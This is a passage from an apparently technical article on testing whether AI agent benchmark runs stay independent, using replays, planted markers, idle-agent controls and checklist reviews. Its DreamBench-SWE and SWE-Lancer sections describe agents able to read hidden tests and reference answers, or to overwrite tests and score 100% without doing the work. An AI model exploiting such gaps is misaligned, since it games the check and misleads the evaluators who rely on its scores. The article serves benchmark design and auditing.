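Ordinary tests run quickly. The largest human-written test suite that Zhang and colleagues searched had 3,875 tests, and running it in 1,000 random orders took about an hour and a half. Running WebArena 1,000 times would take almost two years at five minutes per case, with four cases running at a time.

Testing pairs of cases directly doesn't help much. WebArena's 812 cases form 812 × 811 = 658,532 ordered pairs. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) covers pairs more efficiently with a *Tuscan square*, a set of orders in which each case runs directly after every other case once. For WebArena, 812 orders would be enough, but they would take 659,344 case runs and test each pair only once.

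With an agent, one try says very little. Zhang and colleagues left out tests whose results vary by chance, but almost every agent case is like that. If an agent passes a case half the time, its result alone and its result after another case will differ half the time even when the cases are independent. The evaluator has to compare pass rates, and the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

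n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 50% to 40%, the formula gives 384, and a slightly more careful version gives about 390. Repeating every WebArena pair 390 times would take 257 million repetitions. Even if no case affected any other, about 33,000 pairs would look dependent by chance.

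Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. A fall from 50% to 20% needs about 40 per condition, so this method is practical for a few suspicious pairs.

Shuffled passes can also show whether damage builds up during a pass. The evaluator restores the sites before each pass, runs the cases in a new random order, and compares the agent's scores in the first and second halves. Ten passes of 812 cases would probably reveal a drop of 3 or 4 points, but they would not reveal a loss as small as the 1–2% that AgentLab's documentation suggests for WebArena, or larger effects that cancel out.

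Agent evaluators also have to check whether running a case once changes its result the next time. Zhang and colleagues found only one test that gave a different result when it ran twice, and they excluded such tests from their formal definition because testing tools rarely repeat a test in one session. Agent evaluators routinely repeat cases, and deleting the newest order in the example shop is a case that would be affected.

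### Replaying fixed actions

A cheaper approach is to take the model out of the test. The evaluator records a successful run of each case from a clean start, and a program then repeats the same clicks and commands. Casheekar and Tangirala used fixed actions in this way to study delayed writes. Because the actions can't vary, a few repetitions can replace several hundred runs with the model.

AgentLab's ReproducibilityAgent could help check that cases were independent. It repeats the actions of an earlier run and displays the differences between the original observations and the new ones. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues built it to detect changes in benchmarks over time, but it would also show changes left by other cases. They find the first few steps the most informative, since the two runs may diverge quickly after that.

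A search for carryover could go like this:

1. Replay each recording several times from a clean start, and drop any that don't pass every time.
2. Replay the remaining cases in random order without resetting anything, and note every case whose pages or result changed.
3. For each affected case, restore the environment, replay half of the cases that came before it, and then replay the affected case.
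4. If the change appears again, keep that half. Otherwise, keep the other half. Repeat until one case is left.
5. Restore the environment and replay only that case and the affected one, to confirm the connection.

If 600 cases came before the affected one, this takes about ten rounds and 600 replays of earlier cases. It can fail when two earlier cases cause the change together, because halving may separate them, but the last step would reveal the mistake. This may not happen often, since only two of the 96 tests that Zhang and colleagues studied were known to need three tests to show their dependence. However, an agent's run usually changes more than a short software test does.

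Comparing the pages matters as much as comparing the results. In the shop, a recording of the counting case always ends with the answer "5", so it will pass even if an earlier case has deleted an order. The deletion shows up only on the page, which now lists four orders.

Replays also don't reveal the damage that a different agent might do by mistake, because they repeat what one agent did on one occasion. They can raise false alarms, since a recording may fail because a button has moved, even if a real agent would find it easily. A replay without pauses for the model to think runs much faster than an agent does, so a delayed write may land in a different case. Keeping the original pauses avoids this but makes the search slower.

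The evaluator also needs a successful run to record. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include an automatic solver for every task, which would provide such a run. They found no such solver for WebArena or OSWorld, so an evaluator using those benchmarks would have to rely on successful runs by agents or people, and would have no recording for a case that nobody had solved.

### Planting markers

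An evaluator can also test a particular contamination route directly by leaving something recognisable in one run and looking for it in the next. *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)*, a test from LatticeFlow, which sells AI evaluation software, does this for memory and files.

To test whether memory carries over between sessions, the harness gives the agent a unique secret in session A. In session B, the agent is asked whether it knows the secret, and another model judges the reply. To test whether files carry over, the harness prompts the agent in session A to write a unique string to a known location and checks that the write succeeded. In session B, it prompts the agent to read that location, then searches for the string in the output of every tool the agent used. In one of LatticeFlow's examples, the agent has no memory of the secret but can still read the file, so the session passes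 the memory test and fails the file test.

The file test is more convincing than asking the agent about a secret, because the agent may deny knowing a secret that is still in its notes or fail to retrieve it. An evaluator with access to the notes could search them directly to see whether the secret is still there.

The same method works for other kinds of state. Without running an agent, the harness can leave markers such as a database record, a git commit, a small background program or a queued message, then reset the environment and look for each one. It should also look for each marker before the reset, to confirm that the search can find it. For queues and other slow services, it should look again some time after the reset.

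A missing marker shows only that the reset cleared that kind of state in that place. For example, planting a file in the agent's working folder doesn't test whether the reset removes packages installed elsewhere.

### Comparing the restored state and running an idle agent

Comparing the whole restored environment with the original can reveal changes that nobody thought to mark. The harness lists the files, database records, installed packages and running programs in both, and reports any differences. Some differences are normal, such as timestamps and session numbers. Comparing two copies that no agent has used shows which differences to ignore.

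An agent that does nothing is an easy control to run. If it fails a case from a clean start but passes the same case after other runs, an earlier run probably left the task completed. The clean run is necessary because an idle agent can pass some cases anyway. Zhu and colleagues found that an idle agent would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline cases, because in those cases the customer asks for something impossible and the correct response is to change nothing. Nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed published no results for any trivial agent.

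Testers can also replace the suspected polluter with an idle run. If a case still fails after an idle run, the polluter's actions didn't cause the failure. The no-write condition in the delayed-write experiment served this purpose.

It also helps to alternate the two conditions instead of running all the isolated cases in one week and all the others in the next. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to outside websites had broken 13 of the 46 problems in OSWorld's Chrome section. If a site changes between the two weeks, the comparison will show a difference that the order of the cases did not cause.

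### Hidden answers in DreamBench-SWE

These checks have already led one researcher to set aside a full set of results, although the fault was not carryover. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether coding agents remember details from earlier sessions. In a typical case, a reviewer in an early session asks the agent to include an exact, arbitrary marker in future code. A hidden test in the last session passes only if the agent reproduces the marker, so an agent that can read the test can pass without remembering anything.

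An audit found that the coding agents could read files outside their task folders. A model that worked between sessions could also run from the benchmark's main folder. This exposed hidden tests and reference solutions, so Singh stopped using the first results as evidence. The audit doesn't establish how much the exposed answers helped. One memory method scored about 73% before the fix, 59% in an early isolated rerun and 49.4% in the final run, but the final run included new cases.

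For the rerun, each agent worked in a container with its task files and the login details for its model, but none of the benchmark's hidden material. If a container wasn't available, the harness recorded a failure instead of running the agent without one. Three isolation tests passed. They checked that the agent's container couldn't see the hidden tests, the reference solutions or the rest of the benchmark. They also checked that neither model could read a file planted outside its container, and that both models still worked, since a crashed model would also have failed to read the file. The containers could still reach the internet because the agents used a hosted model, and Singh doesn't claim that the network was isolated.

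An automatic scan still flagged some of the new runs. The flagged strings, such as "arity=2", also appeared in material the agents were allowed to see, and Singh found no sign that an agent had opened a hidden file. Long random strings would have made such false matches much less likely.

This was a failure to isolate the agents from the answers, not a leftover from an earlier run, so resets would not have helped. Shuffling the cases would probably not have revealed the problem either, because the files were equally accessible in every run. Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% while completing none of the jobs.

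### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks

Readers of a benchmark usually can't run these checks themselves, so they depend on what its developers report. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) covers case design, grading and the reporting of results. It includes an item on whether the benchmark fully clears old data and state before each new task, and separate items on whether agents are isolated from the correct answers and whether the environment stays fixed after release.

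Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their cases, seven had flaws in their grading, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting. Nine of the ten passed the checklist's item on leftover state. BIRD, in which agents write database queries, failed because it neither made its database read-only nor restored it between runs, so a query that changed the data could affect later cases.

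Nine of the ten benchmarks passed, but inconsistent evidence about two of them makes that result less reassuring. WebArena passed because "the state is cleared between runs", although the instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces call for only one reset per full pass through the tasks. The paper's text uses KernelBench as an example of leftover state, but the detailed assessment passes it on that item and faults it for exposing the correct answers.

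For five of the nine that passed, the stated reason was that the benchmark uses containers or virtual machines. This is good evidence that files inside the machine are isolated, but not that services outside it are. The item would be more informative if it asked for the result of a marker test.

### The review of ten public protocols

In their August 2026 review, Casheekar and Tangirala checked only whether a reader could tell from public documents if results were final and runs were separate. They counted a rule as explicit only if a public source stated both the rule and the resources it covered.

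| Benchmark | Reset or deliberate retention | Unfinished work | Evidence for counting runs separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Explicit | Partial | Explicit |
| τ-bench | Explicit | Not applicable | Explicit |
| AgentCanary | Explicit | Partial | Explicit |
| ToolSandbox | Explicit | Not applicable | Partial |
| WebArena | Explicit | Not reported | Partial |
| WorkArena | Explicit | Not reported | Partial |
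| OSWorld | Explicit | Not reported | Partial |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Explicit | Not reported | Partial |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | Partial | Not reported | Partial |
| RE-Bench | Partial | Not reported | Partial |

Eight of the ten benchmarks explicitly state their reset or retention rule, but only three give explicit evidence for counting runs separately. WorkArena's documentation, for example, describes the cleanup for each case but doesn't report any check that it worked. Six of the ten don't say what happens to unfinished work.

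The review measures what benchmark developers documented, not whether contamination occurred. A benchmark may have safeguards that its developers never described, and the review doesn't claim that any score is wrong. One reviewer did all the coding, and nobody independently repeated it. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the ten benchmarks by hand. They took five from the assessment by Zhu and colleagues and picked the other five for having descriptions that mentioned persistent services, long computations or system monitoring. Such benchmarks have more to document than most, so the proportions may not hold for agent benchmarks in general.

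The two assessments also share some evidence, because Casheekar and Tangirala relied partly on the checklist's findings to code several benchmarks, including WebArena. If the checklist is ambiguous about when WebArena resets its sites, so is the "explicit" entry in the table.

### A record of unfinished effects

An agent's log may show that it requested a deletion without showing whether the deletion ever happened. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore propose an *open-effects record*. The evaluator adds an entry whenever an action starts or creates something that might still be active, change later or reach another run. They illustrate it with the delayed write from their own experiment. An entry for the queued deletion in the example shop, with invented details, might look like this:

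| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and case | Run 1, case A |
| Action that started it | Step 7, 10:02:14: delete order 5 |
| Resource and the system that controls it | Order 5, controlled by the shop's deletion queue |
| Identifier for checking it | Job 318 |
| Status when the agent stopped | Pending |
| What could still happen | The deletion succeeds or fails |
| Route to other runs | Case B uses the same database |
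| Latest check | 10:02:31: the queue reports job 318 complete, and the database has four orders |
| Treatment in the analysis | Closed: the harness restored and checked all five orders before case B |

With the identifier, the evaluator can query the shop to find out what happened instead of relying on the agent's account. The record also keeps the system's state separate from how the analysis treats the cases. If the harness had started case B while the job was pending, the evaluator could count A and B as one observation, but the job's recorded status would still be "pending".

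The work needed to check and report independence depends on the benchmark. For a simulator that finishes every action before it replies, a short statement saying so may be enough, while an agent with internet access could produce a long list of entries. The harness can create many of these automatically from tool calls and process monitors, and the agent can report others.

Casheekar and Tangirala haven't tested the record on a full benchmark, and it can only include effects that a person or a tool detected. An empty record might mean that nothing was left unfinished, or that the harness didn't monitor the right service. Starting a delayed job on purpose and checking that it appears in the record would help distinguish the two.
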